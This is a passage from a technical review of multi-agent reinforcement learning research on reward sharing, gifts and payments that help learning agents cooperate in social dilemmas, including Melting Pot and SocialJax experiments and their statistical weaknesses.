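They also tried a "weak-link" game, in which five players choose an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. The agents coordinated poorly on the highest effort even when all of them were prosocial. Reward exchange faces the same obstacle, because a player that works harder than the least active member raises nobody's benefit. The extra effort is a pure loss to the group, so no way of dividing rewards makes it worthwhile.

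The two researchers then trained pairs of neural-network agents on small grids. In one game, the agents could pick young plants for 1 point or wait for them to mature, after which picking one gave both agents 2. A single prosocial agent helped here, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants and discovered the benefit of waiting. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and catching it together gave each agent 5. One prosocial agent helped little, because the chased agent usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, since they hardly ever reached it at the same moment by chance. Exchange changes how much a joint success is worth to each agent, but this can affect learning only once the agents have succeeded together by chance.

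### Gifts during training

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) tested voluntary transfers in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*. Each agent chose whether to hunt or forage and whether to give the other agent 10 points. The option to give does not change a game's equilibria. In a single round, nobody gives in equilibrium, so gifts could affect only the path of learning.

For each game, 1,024 pairs of agents trained from random starting points, with and without the option to give. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much each action will earn. The table shows how many pairs learned to hunt together, alongside the confidence a hunter needs without exchange and with an equal split.

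| Reward for hunting alone | Confidence needed, no exchange | Confidence needed, equal split | Pairs that hunt, no gifts | Pairs that hunt, gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 37.5% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 43.8% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 45.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest. The small decline in the mildest game is less than two standard errors and may be chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder. Gifts helped less in larger groups, raising the success rate from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent with three fully connected players and from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent with four. When pairs played ten rounds in a row and could see each other's last action, gifts raised the rate from 0 to 19.7 per cent. In every version of Stag Hunt, roughly four pairs in five still failed to reach the better outcome with gifts.

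In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model of learning, which uses exact average rewards, gifting changes the learning paths only through the points the giver loses. Gifts received cancel out of the equations because a partner receives them whether it hunts or forages, so discarding the 10 points would produce the same paths. While agents still try gifting, the loss makes both ordinary actions look good by comparison, and whichever is already more common grows faster. This can lead a pair that hunts slightly more often than it forages to settle on hunting when it otherwise would not. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to reduced risk, since a gift can compensate a partner who hunts alone, but on average gifts give the partner no more reason to hunt than before. The deep Q-networks may have benefited for other reasons, such as the extra randomness in their rewards.

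The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reward exchange, where the amount an agent receives does depend on how its action affected the other agent. But it shows that transfers can change which equilibrium learners reach, even if those transfers vanish in equilibrium.

### Learners with no regret

Results for one learning rule may not hold for another, so economists and computer scientists often assume only that a learner has no regret. An agent's regret over a series of rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what the others did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero as the rounds continue. Many standard algorithms have this property.

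For such learners, the margin by which *s* falls below *s\** limits how often they can defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange, each defection earns an agent 3 − 4*s* fewer points than cooperating would. If its total regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 points, which is typical of algorithms whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it can have defected at most 100/(3 − 4*s*) times. This is 1 per cent of rounds at *s* = 0.5, 5 per cent at *s* = 0.7 and 25 per cent at *s* = 0.74. The limit holds from any starting point, whereas Giannou and colleagues' guarantee covers only learners that begin near the equilibrium. However, the limit requires cooperation to be dominant. In Stag Hunt above *s* = 2/3, learners can defect for ever and have no regret.

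Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study learning agents whose owners can pay one another's agents. Each owner first fixes what its agent will pay for each combination of actions. The agents then play for many rounds and learn from their rewards after payments. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earns 1/3 without payments. If the first owner offers slightly more than 1/3 for the second agent's cooperation, the second agent learns to cooperate while the first continues to defect. The first owner then gets nearly 5/3 and the second slightly more than 1/3.

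Applying their method to the opening game shows who gains from different policies. Amounts are rounded, since each payment must be slightly above 1.

| Payment policy | What the agents learn | Owner 1 | Owner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Owner 1 pays for agent 2's cooperation | Agent 1 defects, agent 2 cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Owner 1 also commits its own agent to cooperating | Both cooperate | 2 | 4 |
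| Each owner pays for the other's cooperation | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |

An owner can commit its agent to cooperating by promising to pay the other owner a large sum whenever the agent defects. The agent learns not to defect, so the owner pays only during early training. But an owner acting alone would rather let its agent defect, which leaves the total reward at 4 instead of 6. If both owners pay, the payments cancel, and neither can gain more than a trivial amount by changing its policy.

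Owners pay less when cooperation is already an equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, either owner can make the promise to lone cooperators described earlier, and the average payment per round falls to zero as the agents learn to cooperate. Kolumbus and colleagues prove more generally that if learners could settle on an outcome worse than the best pure-strategy equilibrium, then for at least one such set of learners, at least one owner would gain by starting to pay.

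They also prove that with two owners, neither ends up worse off in any equilibrium of the payment policies than without payments. With three or more, an owner can end up worse off because it may be unable to counter payments between others that harm it. People outside the arrangement can lose too. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, payments between bidding agents can support a collusive outcome in which the seller earns nothing.

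An outsider can also use payments to move learners from one equilibrium to another. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator that knows the game, observes play and can add rewards but not take any away. They prove that no fixed total budget is always enough, because no-regret learners may make an unlimited number of mistakes as long as the mistakes become rare, and so can still be making them after the budget is spent. But the average payment per round can fall to zero.

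Their method for ordinary payoff tables resembles the promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays each player a small bonus α for taking the target action, plus a further 1 if somebody else deviates. The bonus makes the target action strictly better, so each time a player deviates, their regret grows by at least α.

A smaller bonus α directly adds less to the average payment but permits more deviations, each of which may trigger a payment of 1. The average payment is at most about α + ε/α, where ε is a constant times the learners' average regret. This bound is smallest when α is the square root of ε. For typical algorithms, both the average payment and the frequency of deviations then shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds.

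Such payments cannot replace exchange in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation is not an equilibrium there and an outsider would have to keep paying. But the two methods could be combined. In the version where mutual defection gives each player 1.5, exchange makes cooperation an equilibrium below *s* = 0.75 but dominant only below 0.625. Players could keep 70 per cent of their rewards and use a temporary subsidy to reach the cooperative equilibrium, instead of permanently giving up another 7.5 per cent to make cooperation dominant.

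Games with many steps are harder to steer because a mediator usually sees only what happened, not what players would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues construct a many-player Stag Hunt in which players who expect the others to forage rarely reach the point where a lone hunter could be compensated. Payments at that point must be large to influence players' choices, and no fixed limit per round works for every such game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, *T*, steering is possible, but the guaranteed rate slows to *T*^(−1/8). At that rate, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

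A mediator that does not know the agents' payoffs must first learn them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies how to infer no-regret learners' payoffs from their responses to payments. Its lower bound on the total payment grows with the number of rounds needed to learn a game with one fewer agent. The proof adds an agent that can make everyone else's choices irrelevant, so the mediator must pay that agent in every round to be able to infer the others' payoffs.

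### Populations that imitate success

Some learners copy others who do well instead of judging actions by their own experience. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) analyses a population of *N* players in which a cooperator gives up *c* so that another player gains *b*. From time to time, one player compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that player's action. The probability of copying rises with the other player's payoff advantage, and the intensity of selection, β, determines how steeply. Very rarely, a player switches action at random.

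Because random switches are rare, the population spends nearly all its time either fully cooperating or fully defecting. An institution can reward each cooperator, or fine each defector, by an amount θ. For the population to cooperate at least a fraction ω of the time, θ must be at least

*c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((*N* − 1)β).

The first term covers the cost of cooperating. The second arises because players don't play against themselves, so a defector meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does. The third is the margin for noise. With *c* = 1, *b* = 1.8 and β = 1, cooperation 70 per cent of the time requires an incentive of 2.32 in a population of three but 1.05 in a population of fifty.

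The same reasoning gives the level of exchange that such a population needs. If its members play the opening Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and exchange rewards within each pair, they must keep no more than

*s* = 3/4 − 1/(2*N*) − ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (4*N*β).

At β = 1, imitators cooperate 95 per cent of the time only if *s* is at most 0.63 with ten players and 0.725 with fifty. A softmax learner with a precision of 1 would cooperate only 73 per cent of the time even if it pooled all its rewards. The imitators need much less margin because their errors do not affect every decision. Defection that appears by chance must spread through the whole population over many comparisons, which is unlikely if defectors have even a small disadvantage in each. A designer therefore has to know both how randomness enters the learning process and how much there is.

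Duong and Han also calculate what the institution spends while cooperators and defectors coexist, leaving out any rewards it continues to pay once everybody cooperates. When selection is weak, fines cost less than rewards if the goal is cooperation more than half the time, and rewards cost less if the goal is lower. Their method requires that the advantage of defecting not depend on the number of cooperators, which excludes Chicken and Stag Hunt. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) covers the broader class of two-player games, as well as games of collective risk.

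A larger incentive can cost an institution less in total than the smallest one that achieves the desired level of cooperation. In one of Duong and Han's examples, with three players and β = 10, an incentive of 1.94 is enough for 70 per cent cooperation and costs 26.4 in total, while an incentive of 2.16 costs 25.6. Close to the threshold, cooperators and defectors earn almost the same, so the population drifts between them for a long time while the institution keeps paying. A larger incentive ends the drift sooner. Raising the incentive can lower the total cost only when β exceeds a critical value, which is 5.75 in this example. Below that value, every increase raises the total cost.

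## Estimating the threshold by training agents

A game in which agents roam a landscape for two thousand steps has no payoff table, because nobody can list every policy and cooperation is a matter of degree. In their 2025 paper on Markov games, Willis and colleagues therefore estimate *s\** by experiment. They train agents at different levels of exchange and look for the largest *s* at which the group earns about as much in total as it does under a common team reward. They try the method on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for multi-agent learning.

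### The procedure

The experiment has five steps:

1. Tune the learning algorithm's settings on a version of the game with one agent.
2. Train one agent, then add others one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent maximises only its own reward.
3. Lower *s* in steps. At each step, the agents continue from the policies they learned at the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several seeds, the random numbers that determine how training starts and unfolds.
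5. Find the *s* with the highest average total reward. The estimate of *s\** is the largest *s* whose average is not statistically worse.

With one agent, the settings that earn the most reward are those that help it learn best, but in a group, a better learner may only discover sooner how to exploit the others, which lowers everyone's reward. Gradually adding agents lets the policies learn how the game works before they have to play with many others. Gradually lowering *s* reduces the risk that a sudden change in reward makes the agents forget what they learned.

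The agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which makes rewarding actions more likely but limits how far a policy can change in one update. Willis and colleagues chose it because it is easy to use and widely adopted. They gave each agent its own neural network so that agents could take on different roles. Each stage of training lasted 18 million steps. With seven group sizes and nine levels of exchange, training with one seed takes 288 million steps, which helps explain why they used only five seeds.

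Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder. If both cooperation and defection attract learners, agents that start from neutral policies may end up cooperating only because they started in cooperation's basin of attraction. Agents that have already learned to be selfish probably start in defection's basin, so if they stop defecting once exchange begins, defection no longer attracts them. The procedure therefore tests for the stricter standard, dominance, but cannot prove it because five seeds sample very few of the possible starting points.

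For the comparison in step 5, Willis and colleagues name Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single control and corrects for the greater chance of a false positive when making many comparisons. They counted a level of exchange as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. This cutoff is looser than the customary 0.05, so it rejects more levels and errs towards more sharing.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

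In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 point each from six patches. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. During the selfish stage, groups of two to four agents managed the patches well, but with five or more, total reward collapsed. An agent that picks an apple gets its full value but shares the loss from slower regrowth with the whole group, so its own share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

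In Clean Up, which also has seven agents, apples stop growing once pollution in the river reaches 40 per cent. An untrained agent would have to clean for many steps before seeing any apples. Willis and colleagues therefore capped pollution at 40 per cent while tuning, so that any cleaning produced some apples, and started training from the resulting policy.

An agent in these games usually chooses between taking something and leaving it for another agent. Willis and colleagues therefore set the level of exchange by the ratio ρ of the weight on an agent's own reward to the weight on each co-player's. With *n* agents, each keeps a share *s* = ρ/(ρ + *n* − 1) of its own reward. At 5:2 with seven agents, each keeps 29 per cent and gives nearly 12 per cent to each of the others. They used nine ratios, from 20:1 to 1:1, where all agents receive the same team reward. The table shows the average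 total reward at ratios around the threshold, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| *s* | Own reward : each co-player's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5:1 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 3:1 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 5:2 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2:1 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 5:3 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 4:3 | – | 4,313 (504) |

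In Commons Harvest, total reward nearly doubled as *s* fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and it was no higher at any other level. Willis and colleagues conclude that *s\** is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. The large spread at higher values of *s* probably means that some seeds had already recovered from overharvesting while others had not. All five had recovered by 0.29. In Clean Up, total reward peaked at 0.25 and the test rejected 0.29, so they place *s\** between 0.25 and 0.29.

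The ratio is easier to compare across games than *s*, because at the threshold it equals *L*/*a* regardless of the number of agents. It is 3:1 in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, between 5:2 and 3:1 in Commons Harvest, and between 2:1 and 5:2 in Clean Up, so the temptation is nearly the same in the first two games and somewhat stronger in Clean Up. Agents keep less than a third of their reward in Commons Harvest, compared with three quarters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because each has to give a share to six others.

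In recordings of Clean Up made before exchange was introduced, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of the other agents' rewards.

### A game that turned out not to be a dilemma

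The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points, divided among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Lowering *s* reduced total reward slightly, even though the game looks like a social dilemma. An agent gets 1 point for eating a red mushroom and only 0.4 for eating a green one.

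Willis and colleagues found the reason with a Schelling diagram. To draw one, an experimenter picks some trained policies to represent cooperation and others to represent defection, then has them play in every possible mix. For each number of cooperating co-players, the diagram shows what an agent earns by cooperating and what it earns by defecting. If total reward is plotted too, the diagram shows whether the game meets the three conditions for a social dilemma.

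Commons Harvest and Clean Up met all three conditions for a social dilemma. Externality Mushrooms did not, because total reward was highest with one defector, and in a social dilemma every additional cooperator raises total reward.

The "cooperative" policies in this last diagram were also selfish, since they came from step 2, where each agent maximises its own reward. The "defecting" policies came from agents with the same goal that trained in the full group from the start. In a small group, eating green gives an agent more immediate reward, because fewer agents divide the 2 points. Agents that started in small groups learned to eat green and continued as the group grew. This served their own interests, because more green mushrooms grew and the others ate those too. Agents that started in the full group ate almost only red, because the benefit of eating green arrived too late for PPO to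 connect it with the action.

Low reward among selfish learners is therefore not enough to show that a game is a social dilemma. The agents may have failed to learn what was in their own interest, which can be corrected without changing their incentives.

### Starting from neutral policies

To check their two estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new groups without the gradual build-up. Each agent started from a policy it had learned alone, so it could play the game but had never played with another agent. The agents did not learn to cooperate without exchange, but they did with a team reward or at the estimated *s\**, which gave the best results in both games.

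Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated range also reached cooperation, but more slowly. Cooperation and defection may both attract learners at that level, so the outcome depends on where they start. Alternatively, selfish agents might also have recovered at that level with longer training, since learning slows down near a threshold. If so, the true *s\** is higher than the estimate. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Willis and colleagues recommend staying at *s\**, where even selfish groups recovered.

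### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Partial sharing worked better than full sharing, even though full sharing gives every agent the right incentive. Willis and colleagues suggest that the cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Under full sharing, an agent's reward goes up whenever anybody picks an apple, whatever the agent itself was doing.

If the agents' rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, an agent's own harvest accounts for a fraction ρ²/(ρ² + *n* − 1) of the variance in its reward after exchange. With seven agents, this is 51 per cent at a ratio of 5:2 but only 14 per cent under a team reward. The other 86 per cent is noise to the agent, so the agent needs much more experience to detect the effect of its own actions.

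A related problem is the "lazy agent", which learns to do little because it gets rewarded without effort. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* describes a severe case in Clean Up, where seven agents with separate networks trained on the sum of all rewards. Only two learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the group's total levelled off near 40 apples per episode. The same agents collected about 120 when they maximised the sum of the logarithms of their long-run rewards, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to an agent that has little. Even with this objective, agents did best with a weight of 0.7 on the others and worst with full weight.

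These runs lasted 300,000 steps, one-sixtieth the length of a single stage in Willis and colleagues' experiment. They show that a team reward makes early learning hard, but they leave open whether agents would overcome the difficulty with more training. An agent without apples isn't necessarily lazy, as the full-time cleaner shows, so an experimenter has to look at what the agents do as well as what they earn.

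Lowering *s* raises total reward by improving the agents' incentives, but reduces it by making their feedback less clear. A threshold based on total reward reflects both effects, whereas *s\** in a payoff table depends only on incentives.

### Nine more games

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up to the earlier 2025 paper, but it is not an independent replication because three of that paper's four authors also worked on it. The team rebuilt nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors, which makes training at least 50 times faster. They trained PPO agents at five fixed ratios and picked the least sharing that reached at least 95 per cent of the best return. They leave formal estimation of *s\** to later work. The table converts their ratios into *s* for eight of the games.

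| Game | Agents | Ratio selected | *s* | Return without exchange | Return at selected ratio | Return with team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 6 | 4:1 | 0.44 | 446 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | 2 | 2:1 | 0.67 | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 2:1 | 0.33 | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 2:1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Harvest: Closed | 7 | 4:3 | 0.18 | 71 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 7 | 4:3 | 0.18 | 69 | 328 | 342 |
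| Harvest: Open | 7 | 1:1 | 0.14 | 67 | 420 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 1:1 | 0.20 | 105 | 505 | 505 |

(The ninth game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents move around an arena, also came out at 2:1. The paper gives it four agents in one place and five in another, so *s* is either 0.40 or 0.33.)

The estimate for Clean Up is again 0.25, but it depends heavily on the benchmark. Willis and colleagues first define *s\** for trained agents as the largest *s* at which they do at least as well as with a team reward. Agents that kept 40 per cent of their rewards earned 1,260, well below the best return of 1,780 but above the 970 they earned with a team reward. By that definition, *s\** in this version of Clean Up is at least 0.40.

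The results for Harvest: Open do not match those for its counterpart, Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues' agents needed a full team reward and earned only 283 of a possible 420 at *s* = 0.25, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents did as well at 0.29 as they ever did. The mismatch may arise because the two versions differ in layout or because only Willis and colleagues lowered *s* in steps. Shared networks are a less likely cause. Guo and colleagues mostly had all agents use one network, but separate networks learned in essentially the same way in the two settings where they compared them, no exchange and a team reward.

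The Schelling diagrams for this game differ too. In Willis and colleagues' diagram, an agent always gets more reward by defecting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Guo and colleagues' diagram, an agent gets more by defecting when some others defect, but more by cooperating when all the others cooperate. The game then resembles a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium without any exchange and the difficulty is reaching it. The kind of dilemma in a Markov game therefore depends partly on which policies represent cooperation and defection.

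In Mushrooms, sharing helped this time. This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' explanation, though the rules also differ slightly. An agent that keeps a fraction *s* earns *s* at once from a red mushroom and 0.75(1 − *s*) from a blue one, so blue pays more per mushroom when *s* is below 3/7. Exchange may therefore have led agents to a policy whose delayed benefits they could not otherwise discover. (Blue mushrooms take twice as long to digest, which reduces this advantage.)

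### Two games with a calculable threshold

The rules of Coins allow a rough estimate of *s\**. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other loses 2. That loss is effectively 3 if the other agent would otherwise have collected the coin itself, so *s\** should lie between 2/3 and 3/4. The training results match this estimate. Guo and colleagues' agents earned 162 at *s* = 0.67, almost the maximum, and only 93 at *s* = 0.80.

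In Gift Refinement, an agent that gives a token away loses 1 point, and the recipient gets three tokens worth 1 point each. An agent should therefore benefit from giving at any ratio below 3:1, especially since the recipient can pass tokens on and triple them again. Yet at 2:1 the agents earned only 299, against 505 with a team reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a particularly strong incentive to free-ride. Given the rules, however, the agents may have had a reason to give but not fully learned to do so. If so, the threshold estimated by training is higher than the level of sharing needed to make giving worthwhile.

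### A weight chosen by hand

Roesch and colleagues also trained PPO agents in versions of Clean Up and Harvest, with five runs each. All agents shared one network, and each agent's reward included an added term of α times total welfare. Their proposed selfishness level for Markov games covers only two players and was too complex to compute here, so they set α by hand. At α = 100, total welfare was clearly higher in both games.

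This is weak evidence about the minimum. The weights on an agent's own reward and each other agent's are in the ratio (1 + α):α, so at α = 100 they are 101 and 100, which is practically a team reward. Willis and colleagues' estimates correspond to an α between 1/2 and 2/3 in Commons Harvest and between 2/3 and 1 in Clean Up, roughly 100 to 200 times smaller. Adding 100 times total welfare also makes all rewards much larger, which can affect learning unless the algorithm rescales them. The full version, *Selfishness Level Induces Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describes its experiments as exploratory.

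### How far to trust the estimates

A range such as 0.29 to 0.33 is the gap between two neighbouring levels on the grid, not a confidence interval, and it leaves out the uncertainty about which levels really pass. The grid is much coarser at high values of *s*. With seven agents, the four highest values that Willis and colleagues tested are 0.77, 0.63, 0.45 and 0.33.

The statistical test can also pass a level of sharing that is worse than the best one. With five seeds and the spread seen in Clean Up, a level's average can fall about 8 per cent short of the best and still pass. With fewer seeds, even larger shortfalls would pass, which tends to lower the estimate of how much agents need to share. Using the best of nine noisy averages as the standard creates the opposite bias, because the highest average is probably inflated by chance, making the other levels look worse than they are.

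The published p-values also do not seem to come from Dunnett's test. When recalculated from the means and standard deviations, they match ordinary t-tests that compare each level with the best without correcting for the number of comparisons. In Clean Up, *s* = 0.29 failed with a p-value of 0.06. With the correction, it would probably have passed, and the estimate would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same range as in Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues' 95 per cent rule would keep the estimate at 0.25, since 4,173 is only 90 per cent of 4,613. That rule sets a clear margin but ignores noise. In Harvest: Open, the 4:3 ratio failed it by 6 points, although the standard deviations were 21 and 35.

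The procedure also increases sharing as training continues. Before agents reach *s* = 0.29, they have trained for 72 million steps at four higher values of *s*. Part of their recovery may come from this extra training rather than from the lower *s*. The validation runs reduce this concern but do not remove it, because they started from different policies.

Finally, the best measured result may be far from the best possible one. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward earned less than one agent on its own, so they would all have been better off if six had waited in an empty corner while the seventh harvested with the policy it had learned alone. The estimate of 0.29 is therefore the level at which these learners reach the best cooperation they can find. Agents with a better algorithm might reach a higher level of cooperation that needs more sharing, as in the public goods game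 with two thresholds, or they might learn to cooperate at a higher *s*. Altmann and colleagues note that independent learners often drift into greed and mutual defection because they all adapt at once, so some of the sharing may only make up for a weakness of the learning method.

### A second estimate from the Schelling diagram

Willis and colleagues use their diagrams only to check the three conditions, but in a symmetric game the same data give a rough value for *s\**. Let *C*(*m*) and *D*(*m*) be what an agent earns by cooperating or defecting when *m* of its co-players cooperate. An agent that defects gains *a* = *D*(*m*) − *C*(*m*). Each co-player then has one cooperator fewer around it, so together they lose

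*L* = *m*[*C*(*m*) − *C*(*m* − 1)] + (*n* − 1 − *m*)[*D*(*m* + 1) − *D*(*m*)].

As in small games, one computes *L*/(*L* + (*n* − 1)*a*) for every *m* where *a* is positive and takes the smallest result. In the four-player Chicken from earlier, with three cooperating co-players, *C*(3) is 3, *C*(2) is 7/3 and *D*(3) is 4. This gives *a* = 1, *L* = 2 and *s* = 0.4, as before.

The calculation needs no training at different levels of exchange, so credit assignment under shared rewards does not distort it directly. But it covers only two kinds of policy. An agent might find a more profitable way to defect than the one in the diagram, and the true threshold would then be lower. If the result differs widely from the one found by training, there is a problem with either the learners or the chosen policies.

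### Checks for an estimate

Anyone who reads or produces such an estimate can test it as follows:

- Draw the Schelling diagram with several pairs of policies. If total reward does not rise with every cooperator, *s\** has no clear meaning for that game.
- Check that selfish agents fail because of their incentives. Train them again with a gradual build-up of the group, and see whether they still do badly.
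- Hold some groups at a level just above the estimate for as long as the whole sweep lasted. If they recover, the estimate is too low.
- Run the sweep backwards, from a team reward towards no exchange. If cooperation survives at levels where selfish agents never reached it, the starting point matters, and a single number hides two thresholds.
- Compare the best result with something other than the same learners, such as a lone agent, a hand-written policy or a centrally controlled team.
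- Fix the acceptable shortfall in advance, and run enough seeds to show that the true shortfall is smaller.
- Repeat the experiment with a second learning algorithm.
- Report the number of agents and the ratio of weights along with *s*, since *s* = 0.25 means 2:1 with seven agents but 1:1 with four.

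## Letting agents adjust the amount while they learn

Finding a threshold by training takes hundreds of millions of steps, and the answer applies to one game with one group size. Agents could instead change how much they transfer while they learn to play. Researchers have tried this with shares of reward, gifts, and payments based on differences in reward. Most of these methods raise cooperation in at least some tests, but researchers rarely check whether a smaller transfer would have been enough.

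### Why small transfers die out

Suppose both agents in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma defect, and agent 1 starts giving part of its reward to agent 2. Defecting raises agent 2's own reward by 1 and lowers agent 1's by 3, so agent 2 cooperates only if it receives at least a third of agent 1's reward. Agent 1 receives none of agent 2's reward, so it continues to defect.

| Share agent 1 gives | What the agents learn | Agent 1 ends with | Agent 2 ends with |
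|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Both defect | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | Both defect | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Just over 1/3 | Only agent 2 cooperates | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | Only agent 2 cooperates | 2 | 2 |

If agent 1 adjusts its share in small steps and keeps the changes that raise its reward, it returns to giving nothing. Giving a third would more than double its reward, but giving any smaller amount would lower it.

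Agents that look further ahead can do better. An agent that gives away a share *u* of its reward cooperates once it receives (1 − *u*)/3 of the other's. Suppose the agents take turns, and each chooses the share that will earn it the most after both have finished learning. Agent 1 gives 1/3, agent 2 responds with 2/9, agent 1 cuts its share to 7/27, and the shares converge to one quarter each, the smallest equal exchange that resolves the game. To reach it this way, each agent must predict what the other will learn and wait until the other has learned it.

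### Learning the transfer matrix

In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents learn a transfer matrix like **T**. Each agent controls its own row, which here divides losses (negative rewards). The agents try to reduce the price of anarchy, the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. A value of 1 means the worst equilibrium is as good as the best outcome.

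Computing this ratio requires knowing every equilibrium, so each agent estimates it only for the policies between its current one and its next update. Along that short path, a sign of inefficiency is that an agent's loss grows even though everyone is trying to reduce their own. Agent *i*'s estimate is

ρᵢ = 1 + Δ*t* · max(0, growth rate of agent *i*'s loss after transfers + ε),

where Δ*t* is the size of the update and ε is a constant that the experimenter chooses.

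Even a transfer too small to change the final outcome can lower this estimate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving agent 2 a tenth of agent 1's reward cuts agent 2's incentive to defect from 1 to 0.7. Agent 2 still moves towards defection, but more slowly, so agent 1's loss also grows more slowly. Once both agents have settled on defection, their losses stop growing. If ε is zero, they then have no reason to change the matrix, so they can stay at this poor outcome.

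In reinforcement learning, agents cannot calculate how the matrix affects one another's learning. They experiment instead:

1. Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its reward and dividing the rest equally.
2. It changes this division slightly at random and trains under the new one for five to ten updates.
3. It compares its average return with that of the previous trial.
4. If the return fell, it moves its division in the opposite direction to the random change. Otherwise, it leaves the division as it was.
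5. It begins another trial.

Gemp and colleagues first tested exact updates in small games. In one, four drivers each take 65 minutes to get to work. Opening a shortcut tempts all of them to use it, which raises everyone's journey to 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C agents came close to the shortest average time. The paper does not compare the learned shares with a threshold, but a rough one follows from assuming that two roads take 10 minutes for each driver on them, two take 45 minutes and the shortcut takes no time. These assumptions reproduce both journey times. A driver who leaves the best arrangement for the shortcut then saves 15 minutes but adds 20 minutes in total to the others' journeys. Under equal exchange, drivers could therefore keep at most 31 per cent of their own reward if that arrangement is to be stable.

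They also tested a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate. With two players, the agents learned to minimise their average loss, which means they pooled their losses completely. No partial exchange would have reached the exact optimum, because the game resembles the commons. But keeping three quarters of their own losses would have achieved 75 per cent of the improvement.

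The results in grid games were less consistent. In Coins, agents came close to the best total return, but under various settings they repeatedly returned to defecting for a while, and both became more selfish during these periods. In Clean Up with five agents, D3C raised total reward and agents took turns cleaning, whereas a team reward always led two agents to clean and three to collect apples. In a harvesting game, total reward rose only slowly.

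The experiments on these three games do not show how much the estimate itself contributed, because they have no control group whose agents change their shares at random. Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100, so an agent left its division alone only if its average return rose by at least 500 points during a trial. This is practically impossible in Coins, where an episode has 500 steps and a coin is worth 1 point. Nearly every trial therefore ended with a random change, which could alter the ratio between an agent's two weights by up to about 15 per cent. A fall of 10 points in the return made that change only 1 or 2 per cent larger. Since agents started almost entirely selfish, random changes alone would tend to increase sharing.

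D3C can also learn whom to share with. In a simulated election, two parties with two candidates each compete for one office, and candidates in the same party are tempted to attack each other. Each candidate learned to give about 46 per cent weight to itself, 46 per cent to its party colleague and 4 per cent to each opponent, a pattern that equal exchange cannot produce.

Even full sharing does not guarantee the best outcome. Gemp and colleagues describe a game with two stable outcomes where agents that fully pool their losses reach the worse one from three sevenths of random starting points. More sharing cannot help in those cases, because the problem is the path that learning takes.

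### Sharing with neighbours

In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent has two policies. The upper one decides at every step how the agent divides its reward between itself and its neighbours, and the lower one chooses actions.

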